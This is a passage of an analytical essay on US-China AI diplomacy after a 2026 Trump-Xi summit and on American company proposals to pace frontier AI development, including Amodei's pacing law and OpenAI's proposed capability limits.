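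At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global rules that could "control or stifle" AI, in the words of EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, but China's account of the meeting did not mention any agreed mechanism. Xi's position was also easier to take, because international limits would probably slow the United States, as the leader in AI, more than China, and Xi did not offer to open Chinese data centres to inspection.

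Much of the progress depended on Trump and Xi personally. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that Trump told Xi they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That reassurance ends when either leaves office, which is Patell and Guest's type shift problem. The dialogue and the channel may prove more valuable than the friendship if officials keep using them under later leaders.

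### Pacing proposals from American companies

Some American AI companies have gone further than their government in proposing to slow themselves down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, outlined a law for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the law would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

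An American law of this kind would not deny China any capability. It could even reassure Beijing, because the waiting period would slow the intelligence recursion that *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts rivals will fear most. But the United States would still be free to reach superintelligence first, though it would have to proceed more carefully.

Pacing might also make denial more tempting. If Chinese companies did not slow down, three or four 60-day waits, or two or three 90-day waits, could use up the American lead of about seven months. Supporters of pacing would then have a reason to demand tighter chip controls. Amodei argued in early 2025 that well-enforced controls could keep the United States and its allies ahead of China. The combination would look to Beijing like an American safety policy that depended on holding China back.

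Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a different proposal on 30 November. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards, and the companies would revise the limits over time.

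If Chinese companies joined on equal terms, the proposal would come closer to the shared limit in the example about beliefs. If only American companies joined, China would be free to overtake them, and the American government would probably come under pressure to stop it. The proposal also needs a measure of ability that rivals can trust, because a limit that a company can secretly exceed would do little to reassure a foreign government. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

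Companies' promises may matter more to China than their legal status suggests. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's achievements as part of American state power. If Beijing still sees American companies this way, it could give Washington credit for their visible restraint. It would also treat their warnings about superintelligence and their boasts about leading in AI as American statements.
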